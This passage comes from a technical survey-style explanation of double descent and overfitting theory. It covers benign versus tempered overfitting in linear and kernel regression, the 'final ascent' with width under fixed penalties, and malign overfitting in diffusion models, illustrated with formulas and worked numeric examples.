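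Some peaks are missing from published scaling laws because researchers left them out of the data they fitted. When Ni and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, they assumed a single descent and truncated the second peak in the runs that had one, so the smooth formula is no evidence against double descent. Kim and colleagues describe a similar problem with an earlier formula by Niklas Muennighoff and co-workers, in which the loss never rises with more epochs. Before fitting it, Muennighoff's group had removed most of the runs that overfitted.

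The clearest sign of a peak comes from Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed but used less and less distinct text, repeating it up to 1,024 times. As repetition increased, validation loss rose to a maximum and then fell, while training loss approached zero. For an ordinary model with 80 million parameters, training loss dropped below 0.01 at 512 repetitions of about 3 million distinct tokens.

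A model that does better with less text looks like one past its interpolation threshold. In the ridge table above, the error without a penalty also falls with less data, from 10 with 900 examples to 6 with 500. But in the text experiment, the amount of distinct text and the number of repetitions changed together, so the cause is uncertain. A model that quickly memorises a tiny dataset also has almost no training loss left to drive further changes, which could limit the damage much as early stopping does.

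Jha and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Models with more total parameters overfit more as the training data was repeated more often, even when the number of parameters used per token stayed the same. In a second descent, test error would instead fall as models grew. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the overfitting enough for these models to outperform ordinary ones even with more than 64 repetitions.

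*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studies training data in which a repeated pool supplies only a portion of the tokens, about 10% in its language-model runs. In its linear regression model, excess test loss peaks at a particular pool size. This size increases with the model's capacity, as it would for an interpolation peak, and decreases when the pool repeats more often.

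In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) give a reason the double descent peak may be hard to see in ordinary training. They analyse a random features model with as many parameters as examples and no label noise. One part of the error starts to grow only after a training time of order n^b, where n is the number of examples and b, which is greater than 1, measures how quickly the variances of the underlying features decline. Ten times as much data therefore delays the growth more than tenfold. This part of the error then grows only as the square root of training time, so training four times as long doubles it. Averaging k models divides it by k.

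In experiments with 10 to 100 million tokens of web text, the validation loss of a model of fixed size was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Larger models reached their minimum sooner. Averaging models reduced the later rise, and four models averaged together had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model twice as wide, for the same amount of computation. This rise may not be the same as the growth that the theory predicts, which is specific to the threshold, but stopping training at the lowest validation loss would avoid both.

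## How does benign overfitting fit with a fading peak?

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training labels exactly while the excess risk still falls to zero as the training set grows. The second descent involves a different limit, in which the model widens on a fixed dataset and the interpolation peak fades. Fitting the noise can still do harm far past the peak, and the overfitting is benign only if that harm disappears with more data. In the random features example with three training examples per input dimension, fitting the noise still added 0.32σ² at infinite width.

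### How weak inputs absorb noise

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when minimum-norm linear regression overfits benignly, which depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions.

Suppose there are 100 training examples and 10,001 independent inputs. One strong input has variance 1 and determines the label, apart from noise. Each of the other 10,000 inputs has variance 0.0001 and no effect on the label.

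Each example's weak inputs have a squared length of about 1, and those of two different examples are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of about ±0.01. If a label is off by ε, the model can fit the error by adding ε times that example's weak inputs to its weights. This shifts the prediction for that example by ε, but for any other example by only about 0.01ε. The prediction for a new example gets 100 of these shifts with random signs. Together they come to about 0.1σ, which adds about 0.01σ² to the squared error.

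Estimating the strong input's weight from 100 noisy examples adds another 0.01σ² of excess risk, the usual amount for one weight. The model fits every wrong label exactly, yet fitting noise adds only about 0.02σ² of excess risk in total.

The weak inputs can absorb signal as well as noise. Here the minimum-norm solution gives the strong input about 100/101 of its true weight, so the lost signal is negligible. If the weak inputs had a total variance of 100 instead of 1, the strong input would get only half its true weight.

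### Which spectra are benign

The general theorem uses two effective ranks. Number the directions from strongest to weakest, and write λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … for the variances along them, which are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. After setting aside the k strongest directions, the effective ranks of the rest are

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

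If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If the variances are unequal, both are smaller. (The rank rₖ is unrelated to the signal strength r².)

Now take the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain fixed multiple of n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the noise cost is, up to constant factors,

σ²(k/n + n/Rₖ)

The first term is the usual error from estimating k weights, and the second comes from noise fitted in the weak directions. In the example, k = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so each term is 0.01σ². If k is more than a certain fraction of n, the total error due to noise is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

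With λ₁ scaled to 1, overfitting is benign when three ratios go to zero as n grows:

- **r₀/n:** the total variance is small compared with n, so the weak directions absorb little signal.
- **k/n:** there are few strong directions compared with the number of examples.
- **n/Rₖ:** there are many more weak directions than examples, with similar enough variances to share the noise.

The spectrum λᵢ = 1/i² does not meet the conditions for benign overfitting. The variances beyond the k-th add up to about 1/k, and the largest of them is about 1/k², so their ratio rₖ is only about k. For rₖ to reach a multiple of n, the number of directions set aside, k, must also be about a multiple of n, so k/n does not shrink as n grows. At any point in the list, the next few directions hold much of the remaining variance, so they also absorb much of the noise.

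A slower decline in the variances helps, but their sum must still be finite. Bartlett and colleagues show that for variances proportional to i^(−α)/ln^β(i + 1), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Even then, the error from fitting noise can fall extremely slowly. With β = 2, their formula gives an error that falls roughly as 1/ln n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it requires squaring n, for instance from a thousand to a million.

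They regard such finely balanced spectra as unusual. In the more typical benign case, the number of inputs is finite but grows faster than n. The example fits this case if it has n² weak inputs, each with variance 1/n². The learning problem then changes as the dataset grows. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) accordingly defines benign overfitting as a property of a sequence of problems, in which the dimension, covariance, signal and noise may change with n.

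Whether overfitting is benign also depends on which interpolating solution the training method finds, and optimisers other than plain gradient descent can favour different norms. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove that overfitting is also benign for many of these norms under similar conditions. However, it can be harmful for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. When every input is a random sign times a constant, that solution's excess risk can grow at least as fast as σ² ln n, although earlier work found benign overfitting for the same norm with Gaussian inputs.

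### Between harmless and disastrous

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that most practical interpolating methods fall between benign and catastrophic overfitting. They sort methods by how their test error changes as the number of training samples, n, grows.

| Type | Regression | Classification with K classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Excess risk falls to zero | Error reaches the best possible |
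| Tempered | Excess risk settles at a positive value | Error settles between the best possible and chance |
| Catastrophic | Excess risk grows without limit | Error reaches chance, 1 − 1/K |

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is an example of tempered overfitting. With enough data, the neighbour is almost identical to the new point, but its label is still noisy, so the excess risk settles at σ². *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives the classification version, in which the error approaches roughly twice the lowest possible error.

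Mallinar and colleagues list regression at p = n as catastrophic, which puts the interpolation peak in the same scheme. A formula they use for kernel regression makes the connection clearer. Kernel regression is linear regression on a kernel's features, of which there are usually infinitely many. In an approximation from statistical physics, each direction has a learnability between 0 and 1, the fraction of the true signal in that direction that the model recovers. Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities add up to n. Let v be the sum of their squares divided by n. The noise cost is then

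σ²v/(1 − v)

When p = n, every direction has a learnability of 1, so v = 1 and the excess error from noise is infinite, which is the peak. If the model instead has 100n directions of equal variance, each has a learnability of 0.01, so v = 0.01 and the excess error from noise is about 0.01σ². Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) restate the taxonomy in terms of v in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*. As n grows, v goes to 0 in the benign case, to 1 in the catastrophic case, and to a value in between in the tempered case. Their definition covers only the noise, so fully benign overfitting also requires the bias to vanish.

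For power-law variances λᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, v tends to 1 − 1/α, so noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the test error. For the failed spectrum 1/i², it adds σ², the same as when copying the nearest neighbour. In simulations with 1,024 examples, Mallinar and colleagues found test errors close to this prediction for a range of exponents.

The same calculation covers several familiar kernels when the data have a fixed dimension d.

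| Method | How the variances decline | Noise cost as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression with a fixed ridge penalty | Any rate | 0 |
| Laplace kernel, or ReLU network in the kernel limit | i^(−(1 + 1/d)) | About σ²/d |
| Gaussian kernel | Faster than any power | Infinite |

### Why infinite width doesn't remove the noise cost

The middle row of that table matters most for very wide networks. An infinitely wide ReLU network in the kernel limit is past its interpolation threshold for every finite dataset. But with ten inputs, noise still adds about 0.1σ² to its test error, and neither more width nor more data removes this extra error.

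Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) prove a broader result of this kind in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*. A Sobolev norm measures a function's smoothness by the size of the function and its derivatives up to some order. The result covers every function that fits the noisy labels and whose Sobolev norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for such a fit. In a fixed dimension, and for a certain range of derivative orders, the excess risk of all these functions stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.

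The proof is geometric. If n training points are scattered over a square of area 1, neighbours are about 1/√n apart. To fit a wrong label without harming nearby predictions, the function would have to jump to that label and back within a much smaller distance. Such a narrow spike has large derivatives, and the limit on the norm rules it out for most of the wrong labels. Each wrong label therefore spoils a patch with an area of order 1/n. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 10,000 points give 1,000 patches of about 0.0001 each, and a million points give 100,000 patches of about 0.000001 each, so the total spoiled area is about 0.1 in both cases. In d dimensions the spacing is about n^(−1/d), so the volume of each patch is again about 1/n.

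Earlier proofs covered narrower cases. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, Rakhlin and Zhai showed in 2019 that the added error from noise persists for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions, and Buchholz extended this in 2022 to a wider range of smoothness. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit added more kernels in 2023. Haas and co-workers, however, showed that kernel interpolation can be benign even in a fixed dimension if the kernel's width is chosen suitably. For example, a kernel with a very narrow spike can fit each wrong label without affecting much of the space around it.

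These results apply to networks only to the extent that training favours smooth functions in the same sense. This preference is well established in the kernel limit, but much less so for networks that learn features.

### Are trained networks benign?

Mallinar and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels, trained each network until it fitted all the labels, and measured the test error. They repeated this with increasingly large training sets. If the overfitting is benign, the test error should approach the best possible as the training set grows, even when many training labels are wrong.

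By contrast, when a wide ResNet sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, its test error levelled off as the training set grew, and it levelled off higher when more labels were wrong. Across the classification tasks tested, each additional 10% of flipped labels eventually added about ten percentage points of test error. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, a three-layer network trained on random points in ten dimensions failed to learn it if a small share of labels was wrong.

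Early stopping made a large difference. On photographs of house numbers, ResNets trained with early stopping came close to zero error as n grew, despite the wrong labels. In a regression task, a network's test error fell almost to the best possible value early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise.

This is good evidence that networks trained to interpolation are often tempered at realistic dataset sizes, but weaker evidence about the limit of infinite data. If the extra error from fitting noise fell as slowly as 1/ln n, it would look almost flat in such experiments. Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were at most moderate in size and that interpolating networks might be benign on other tasks.

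Theorems that prove benign overfitting in networks mostly concern shallow networks and inputs with a very high dimension. The dimension has to be high because, as in the linear example, the weak parts of different examples must be almost perpendicular. According to *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024), earlier proofs typically need a dimension of order n² log n or higher, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is on the order of seven million input values per example. The paper lowers the requirement to a dimension proportional to n for two-layer networks trained with a hinge loss, and finds conditions for both harmful and benign overfitting. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, so its dimension is far smaller than its number of examples.

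Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) prove in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* that two-layer networks on a simple classification task show tempered overfitting with one-dimensional inputs and benign overfitting in high dimensions. Their experiments cover the dimensions in between. The type of overfitting can also depend on how error is measured. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof by Joshi, Vardi and Srebro that overfitting in minimum-norm networks with one-dimensional inputs is tempered under absolute error but catastrophic under squared error.

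There are fewer results for deep networks. *Deep lifts* (2026) bounds the error of interpolating networks whose depth grows in proportion to n, when an adversary has altered some of the labels. The extra error in the bound vanishes if the altered share of labels shrinks to zero, but not if the share stays constant. Since this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that any extra error must remain in the constant case.

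### A tiny change can make a benign model tempered

Even in linear regression, small changes in the input variances can determine whether overfitting is benign. Imanov and colleagues start from the same kind of data as the first example, with one strong input and n² weak inputs of variance 1/n². They then raise the variance of n of the weak inputs to 1/n. With n = 100, the variance of 100 of the 10,000 weak inputs rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Each increase is less than 1% of the largest variance, yet their formula gives an added error from noise of about 0.19σ² instead of 0.02σ². As n grows, this error approaches 0.171σ² instead of zero, so the overfitting is now tempered rather than benign.

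The 100 raised inputs have a combined variance of 1, as much as the other 9,900 together, so they absorb a large share of the noise. But there are only 100 of them for 100 examples, which is too few to spread that noise thinly.

Large changes to a few directions do much less harm. Imanov and colleagues prove that changing k directions by any amount changes v by at most 3k/n. Directions with a learnability of about one half matter most, because much stronger directions are already almost fully fitted and much weaker ones each have very little effect.

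They tested this on 1,797 small images of digits, using 3,000 random ReLU features and 300 training examples. Multiplying the variance of the five strongest directions by 1,000 left v almost unchanged. Doing the same to 300 weak directions raised v from 0.53 to 0.73, which increases the noise cost from about 1.1σ² to 2.7σ², even though the largest change to any of their variances was only 28% of the top variance. Their simulations agreed well with the formula in both cases, but not when they multiplied the variance of the 20 strongest directions by 1,000. The formula then predicted no change, while the simulated v rose to 0.78. They attribute the mismatch to dependence between strong and weak directions, which the list of variances leaves out.

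It is hard to tell from data whether overfitting is benign. A covariance estimate can be accurate by the usual measures and still lead to the wrong conclusion about the type of overfitting, and real data can violate the assumptions behind the formula.

A single dataset also can't determine what happens as n grows. The altered example, with 100 training examples and 100 raised inputs, could belong to either of two sequences of problems. In one, the number of raised inputs stays at 100 as n grows, so their effect on v is at most 300/n, which goes to zero. In the other, the number of raised inputs grows in proportion to n, and the model stays tempered.

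### The peak can fade to different floors

The peak and the remaining error from noise are separate features of the same curve. Two linear models can illustrate this. In both, a few strong inputs carry all the signal and any further inputs carry none. In the first model, the further inputs all have the same small variance. In the second, the i-th further input has a variance proportional to 1/i². The formula for v gives these errors from noise when n is large, in units of σ².

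| γ = p/n | Equal variances | Variances falling as 1/i² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 |

Both noise terms diverge at γ = 1 and shrink as the model widens, but the first falls to zero and the second to σ². Subtracting σ² from the right-hand column leaves about 9.8, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, almost the same as the left-hand column. The part due to the peak fades at nearly the same rate in both models, so we can learn very little from that rate about the value the noise term falls to.

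Width has to grow faster than the dataset for either model to reach its floor. A model of fixed size can still return to its peak as the dataset grows, even with a benign spectrum. A fading peak also doesn't guarantee that the floor is benign.

The total excess risk also includes error in learning the signal, so it can have a different limit from the excess risk due to noise. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) studies inputs that vary equally in every direction except one, which has extra variance. Suppose the label depends only on this direction, its true weight is 1, and the ordinary variance and the noise variance are both 1. At γ = 100, the paper's formula gives an excess risk due to noise of 0.01 whatever the extra variance. The total excess risk is about 2 if the extra variance is 1, 25 if it is 100, and 0.02 if it is a million.

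Li and Sonthalia call these cases tempered, catastrophic and benign if the extra variance stays constant, grows as γ or grows as γ³, respectively. They take γ to infinity rather than n, so their labels don't mean quite the same as Mallinar's. "Catastrophic" is a harsh description of the middle case, because the signal also gets stronger there and an excess risk of 25 is only about a quarter of the null risk.

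A wide model can therefore have low error with either kind of floor. In the table's equal-variance model, label noise adds 0.01σ² to the error at γ = 100, and this amount would keep falling with more width. In a ReLU network with 100 inputs, it levels off at about 0.01σ² in the infinite-width kernel limit. If the labels are nearly clean, even a floor of σ² may be too small to notice.

A benign model can have higher error than the tempered network at every practical dataset size. When the i-th variance is proportional to 1/(i ln²(i + 1)), noise still adds roughly 0.1σ² to the benign model's error at a million examples, about ten times the tempered network's floor.

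## Can the error rise again in very wide models?

Test error can fall after the interpolation peak and then rise again as the network gets wider, even when the task and the data stay the same. In linear regression, by contrast, the error climbs back to the null risk because the task grows along with the model. The rise on a fixed task has two well-studied causes. One is that a penalty on large weights loses its effect in wide networks unless its strength grows with width. The other occurs in diffusion models, which generate images, where a wide network can closely approximate the wrong function.

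### A penalty that fades with width

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, named the late rise the "final ascent". They analysed a random features model with linear units and a ridge penalty, for a target that is a linear function of d inputs. The null risk is 1. The number of examples per input, n/d, and the label noise, σ², both grow without limit, while the ratio of noise to data, κ = σ²d/n, stays fixed.

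The total error has two parts. The error in learning the signal falls with width, while the variance due to label noise rises. Let h be the number of hidden units per input, and let λ₀ be the ridge penalty divided by the number of examples per input. With λ₀ = 1, their formula for the noise part becomes

(κ/2)[h + 3 − (h² + h + 6)/√(h² + 4)]

It grows from zero in very narrow networks to κ in infinitely wide ones. The table uses κ = 0.5 and compares this fixed penalty with the best penalty for each width, which also follows from their formulas.

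| Hidden units per input | Signal error, λ₀ = 1 | Noise error, λ₀ = 1 | Total, λ₀ = 1 | Best λ₀ | Total, best λ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Grows with h | 0.33 |

With the fixed penalty, the error is lowest at about 3.5 hidden units per input, where it is 0.36. It then climbs to 0.5.

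The error rises again because a wide network can spread the same function over more weights. Splitting one weight evenly across 100 copies of an input, for example, makes the sum of squared weights 100 times smaller, so a ridge penalty of the same strength penalizes the function 100 times less.

At infinite width, a fixed penalty has no effect and the total error is κ, whatever the value of λ₀. A network with no penalty also has an error of κ at every width of at least one hidden unit per input. The final ascent therefore only raises the penalised network's error to what it would have been without the penalty.

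It also explains why a stronger penalty makes the final ascent more pronounced, a result that Xue and colleagues found surprising. With λ₀ = 50, the error falls to a lower minimum of about 0.33, at around 100 hidden units per input. The endpoint is still 0.5, so the error rises further from its minimum.

More data makes the rise in error smaller. In this model, no penalty can bring the error below κ/(1 + κ), so the error can rise by at most κ²/(1 + κ) as it climbs to κ. That limit is 0.17 when κ = 0.5. With ten times as much data, κ falls to 0.05 and the limit falls to 0.002.

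The formula describes networks with far fewer hidden units than examples, which never interpolate noisy labels, so it doesn't directly cover the region past the interpolation peak. Xue and colleagues covered that region by simulating networks with 100 inputs and up to 10,000 hidden units. They found a final ascent with half as many examples as inputs, where wide networks can interpolate, and also with one, two or four times as many. The ascent didn't occur when both the penalty and the number of examples per input were small.

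The simulations also confirm that the penalty's effect fades. With 200 examples and 10,000 hidden units, label noise added 1.0σ² to the error whether the penalty was 0.01 or 0.2. Ordinary regression on the 100 raw inputs, without a penalty, gives the same figure.

The error rose most with 100 examples, equal to the number of inputs. There, label noise added 10.5σ² with the stronger penalty and 50.2σ² with the weaker one. This is the linear peak at n = d, whose position doesn't depend on width. Widening the network weakened the penalty that had been suppressing this peak. In a large system, the noise error at n = d would keep growing roughly as the square root of the width.

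### Tuning the penalty to the width

With the best penalty for each width, the total error in the table never rises. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) proved in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* that, for random features regression in general, extra features never raise the test error if the ridge penalty takes its best value at each width. They strictly lower it if the features can capture any part of the target. The same is true of extra training examples.

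Nakkiran and colleagues had proved such results only for inputs that vary equally in every direction. The new theorem allows any target, any noise level and any set of variances. However, it applies to an approximate formula for the test error, which treats the features as Gaussian and wasn't derived rigorously. The formula did agree closely with experiments on 256 CIFAR-10 images with random ReLU features.

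Simon and colleagues explain the result by treating a finite set of random features as a noisy approximation to the kernel limit. On this view, the infinitely wide model performs best.

This doesn't contradict the final ascent, because Xue and colleagues kept the penalty fixed while the network grew. Simon and colleagues write the penalty as δ times the number of features, so it grows in proportion to width even when δ is constant. In the table, the best λ₀ for wide networks is close to half the number of hidden units per input, which corresponds to a constant δ.

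If the labels are clean enough, the best penalty can be zero, and then it doesn't matter that a fixed penalty fades. Simon and colleagues worked out when this happens for kernel regression, the infinite-width limit of their model. Suppose that the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−α) and that the target's squared coefficient in that direction is proportional to i^(−β). For large n, interpolation is best only if the noise variance is at most

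(β − α)/(α(α − 1))

times the test error that an interpolating model would have on clean labels. With α = 1.5 and β = 1.8, for example, the noise variance can be up to 0.4 times that error.

As the dataset grows, the error on clean labels shrinks, so any fixed amount of label noise eventually exceeds the limit. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, the best penalty for convolutional kernels was close to zero, but it became positive when Simon and colleagues added enough label noise.

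### The final ascent in trained networks

Xue and colleagues also found the final ascent in networks that train all their layers. They split the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts and trained 34-layer ResNets on each part for 1,000 epochs. With 20% random labels, the test loss showed ordinary double descent at a weight decay of 0.0005 and a final ascent at 0.001. When the labels were noisy enough, the variance rose, fell, and rose again as the networks got wider, as in the theory.

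More data weakened the effect here too. With 60% random labels and a weight decay of 0.001, the final ascent appeared with a twentieth of the data. It disappeared with half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.

The kind of label noise also matters. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with 40% wrong labels, the final ascent occurred when the errors confused similar classes, such as labelling trucks as cars, but not when they were random. At the commonly used weight decay of 0.0005, 30% wrong labels of the first kind were enough. Real labelling mistakes resemble these systematic errors more than random ones, so experiments with random labels may understate the problem.

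The error can also rise again with early-learning regularisation, a training method designed for noisy labels. The method encourages a network to agree with the predictions it made before it memorised the wrong labels. With this method, the final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 training set with 40% random labels, whereas without it there was no ascent even with 60% random labels and a fifth of the data. Xue and colleagues compare the method to a very strong penalty. As in the random features model, a bigger rise doesn't necessarily mean a higher error at large width, since it can also come from a lower minimum at medium width.

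They also made networks sparser by fixing a random share of the weights at zero. In their theory, keeping half of the trainable weights has exactly the same effect as doubling the ridge penalty. In a ResNet trained with 50% random labels, the best sparse network had a lower test loss than the best setting of weight decay, so sparsity has an effect beyond that of weight decay in trained networks. Keeping an intermediate share of the weights was also best on car photographs from the web with real labelling errors, at error rates of about 29% and 70%.

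A fading penalty is a plausible but unproven explanation for the rise in these networks. Each width sweep kept its weight decay fixed, so the experiments don't show whether tuning it at every width would remove the rise. It might, since the language models of Kim and colleagues needed more weight decay as they grew.

This final rise in error doesn't always happen either. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) examined networks trained on modular arithmetic problems, some of which had wrong answers. Past the interpolation threshold, test accuracy generally didn't fall as the networks grew, although with some activation functions it levelled off below the best possible value. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks, which delayed the second descent.

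### Diffusion models

Diffusion models can do worse as they grow even without a penalty. A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that was added to an image. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The training task is ordinary regression, so one might expect the error to fall a second time and end below its first minimum.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found a second descent that ends above it. They trained U-Nets, a type of CNN common in image generation, on n small greyscale faces from the CelebA dataset, with n ranging from 512 to 8,192. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters and trained for 2 million steps without weight decay. Ordinary training draws fresh noise each time it uses an image. Urfin and colleagues instead gave each image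 m fixed noise draws, so that a large enough network could fit all nm noisy images exactly.

They also solved a random features version of the problem, again using methods from statistical physics. With p hidden units, the test loss changes as follows:

- **p below n:** the loss falls as the network grows.
- **p between n and nm:** the loss rises.
- **p near nm:** the loss peaks, and the training loss reaches zero.
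- **p above nm:** the loss falls again but settles above its first minimum, at least when the added noise is weak.

The threshold is at nm because each hidden unit has d output weights and each noisy image supplies d numbers to predict. With 1,000 images and 100 noise draws per image, the loss would start to rise at about 1,000 hidden units and peak at about 100,000. In regression with one label per example, the start of the rise and the peak are much closer together.

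The U-Nets behaved similarly. Their peak was near nmd parameters, which is about 17 million for 2,048 images, eight noise draws and 1,024 pixels. Urfin and colleagues don't expect this rule to hold for every architecture, because noisy versions of the same image are strongly correlated and convolutional networks reuse their weights across the image.

Past the peak, the variance falls, as it does in regression. But the bias starts to rise before the peak, and in the solvable model it keeps rising afterwards. The U-Nets' bias also rises after an initial fall, although it has its own peak. Both the bias and the variance level off well above zero.

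### Why the bias grows

To see what goes wrong, suppose that the only training image is a single pixel with a brightness of 0.5, and that the added noise has a typical size of 0.1. A large network can learn that the original brightness is always 0.5 and then predict the noise perfectly for every noisy version of that image.

Adding noise of 0.1 to a new image with a brightness of 0.8 gives 0.9. The network still predicts the noise as if the original were 0.5, so it predicts 0.4. In units of the typical noise size, here 0.1, the prediction is 4 and the correct value is 1, so the squared error is 9. Always predicting zero would give an average error of 1. If the typical noise size were 0.01, the squared error for the same image would be 900. This is why the plateau is higher when the added noise is weaker.

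The same problem arises with real training sets, which contain many images. The function that best removes noise from the training images pulls every noisy input towards one of them. Urfin and colleagues measured how close a network comes to that function by its loss on training images with fresh noise added. This loss became very small in large networks, even for moderate m. The same bias towards simple solutions that helps wide networks in regression led them here to a function that memorises the training set. Urfin and colleagues call the result malign overfitting.

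The number of noise draws, m, determines whether this happens. With m = 1, the problem is ordinary regression, and in the solvable model the second descent ends below the first minimum. The harm from overfitting is already visible at m = 2 and grows with m. As m goes to infinity, the peak moves to infinite width and disappears, leaving a U-shaped curve with its minimum in the under-parameterised region.

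Normal training is close to that limit. Urfin and colleagues estimate that two well-known image generators were trained with about 2,000 different noise draws per image. If the nmd rule held for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the peak would be at about 300 billion parameters. A diffusion model of ordinary size would be on the long rise before the peak, so a smooth U-shaped curve wouldn't rule out a peak at larger sizes.

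This helps reconcile two other sets of results. Marion and Wu (2026, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*) drew fresh noise at every step and, according to Urfin and colleagues, saw no peak in test loss as their networks grew. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026, *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*) also reported a U-shaped curve. When they trained U-Nets of increasing width on part of CIFAR-10, the output went from poor images to good new ones and then to copies of training images.

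Farghly and colleagues also proved that no architecture can avoid the conflict between fitting and generalising unless the dataset is enormous. If the training and test losses are both small, the number of examples must be at least

(8σ√d)^(−d′/2)

Here σ is the smallest amount of noise in training, not label noise, and d′ is the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. If 8σ√d is 0.1 and d′ is 20, the bound is 10 billion examples.

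However, the bound gives no information when 8σ√d is 1 or more, so for CIFAR-10 images it is useful only if σ is below about 0.0023. A shortest diffusion time of 10⁻⁵, one of the common settings that Farghly and colleagues cite, corresponds to a σ of about 0.0045, which is too large. The experiments are therefore better evidence about practical models than the theorem is.

### How large diffusion models avoid the rise

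Regularisation removes both the peak and the high plateau. In their solvable model, Urfin and colleagues found that the test loss falls steadily with width if the ridge penalty is tuned at each width. For the U-Nets, they used early stopping, keeping the version of each network with the lowest test loss. The loss then fell steadily with size, and the largest networks did better than any network trained to the end.

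The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the features of generated and real images, and a lower value is better. For the early-stopped U-Nets, it still went down, up and down again as the networks grew. Urfin and colleagues suspect that the stopping rule caused the rise. In a network with 1.8 million parameters, near the start of that rise, the FID kept improving long after the test loss reached its minimum. The FID also can't detect memorisation, since exact copies of the training images would score well.

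Large training sets give similar protection without deliberate early stopping. Marion and Wu found that the training time before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the number of images. Larger networks memorise sooner, but with a large enough dataset, training ends before memorisation starts. Marion and Wu consider this the main reason diffusion models rarely memorise in practice.

The evidence on malign overfitting comes from small images and from networks much smaller than the best current ones, and the full pattern with a peak has been measured mainly on one dataset. The finding that overfitting is harmful is better supported because it also appears in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

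### Autoencoders

An autoencoder also learns from images or measurements without labels. It compresses each input through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructs it. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on noisy data and tested them on clean data. They proved that linear autoencoders have no double descent when there are enough training examples. In that case, only the size of the bottleneck matters, and a larger bottleneck never raises the error. Non-linear autoencoders showed double descent, and sometimes triple descent, when the training data were noisy enough.

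Some of these networks also had a final ascent. On synthetic data, it appeared when every training example was noisy. In another synthetic experiment, with noise in 40% of the input features, the test loss rose once the hidden layers had more than 300 units. The final ascent also appeared when the training and test data came from different distributions.

Rahimi and colleagues suspect a connection with the final ascent described by Xue and colleagues but haven't analysed the cause. One of their results doesn't fit well with the account based on label noise, which predicts a larger rise with more noise. On measurements of gene activity in single cells, the final ascent appeared when only 0–20% of the training examples had added noise. This isn't a clear contradiction, because the original measurements may contain noise of their own.

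### When the error stays low

All of these late rises can happen without the interpolation peak returning. The error rises in the random features model because the penalty stops working, and in diffusion models because the bias grows, even though the variance keeps falling past the peak. A rise in error at large width is therefore weak evidence that the peak is permanent.

For ordinary regression and classification, the error is most likely to stay low if the labels are nearly clean or there is plenty of data for the amount of noise. With noisier labels, the penalty should grow with the network. The random features theorem guarantees that the error won't rise if it does, but for trained networks this is reasonable to expect but unproven.

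Diffusion models need either early stopping, before the network memorises its training images, or a penalty strong enough to prevent memorisation. Extra width alone can't prevent it, because a wider network only gets closer to the function that memorises the data.

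## What does plotting risk against norm show?

Most double descent curves plot risk against the number of parameters. In some models, the double descent disappears when risk is plotted against the norm (size) of the learned weights instead, and a few researchers have concluded that parameter count is the wrong measure to use. Plotting against norm helps explain what changes at the interpolation threshold, but it can't settle whether the peak fades with width, because the plot no longer shows width.

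### Why measure the weights instead of counting them

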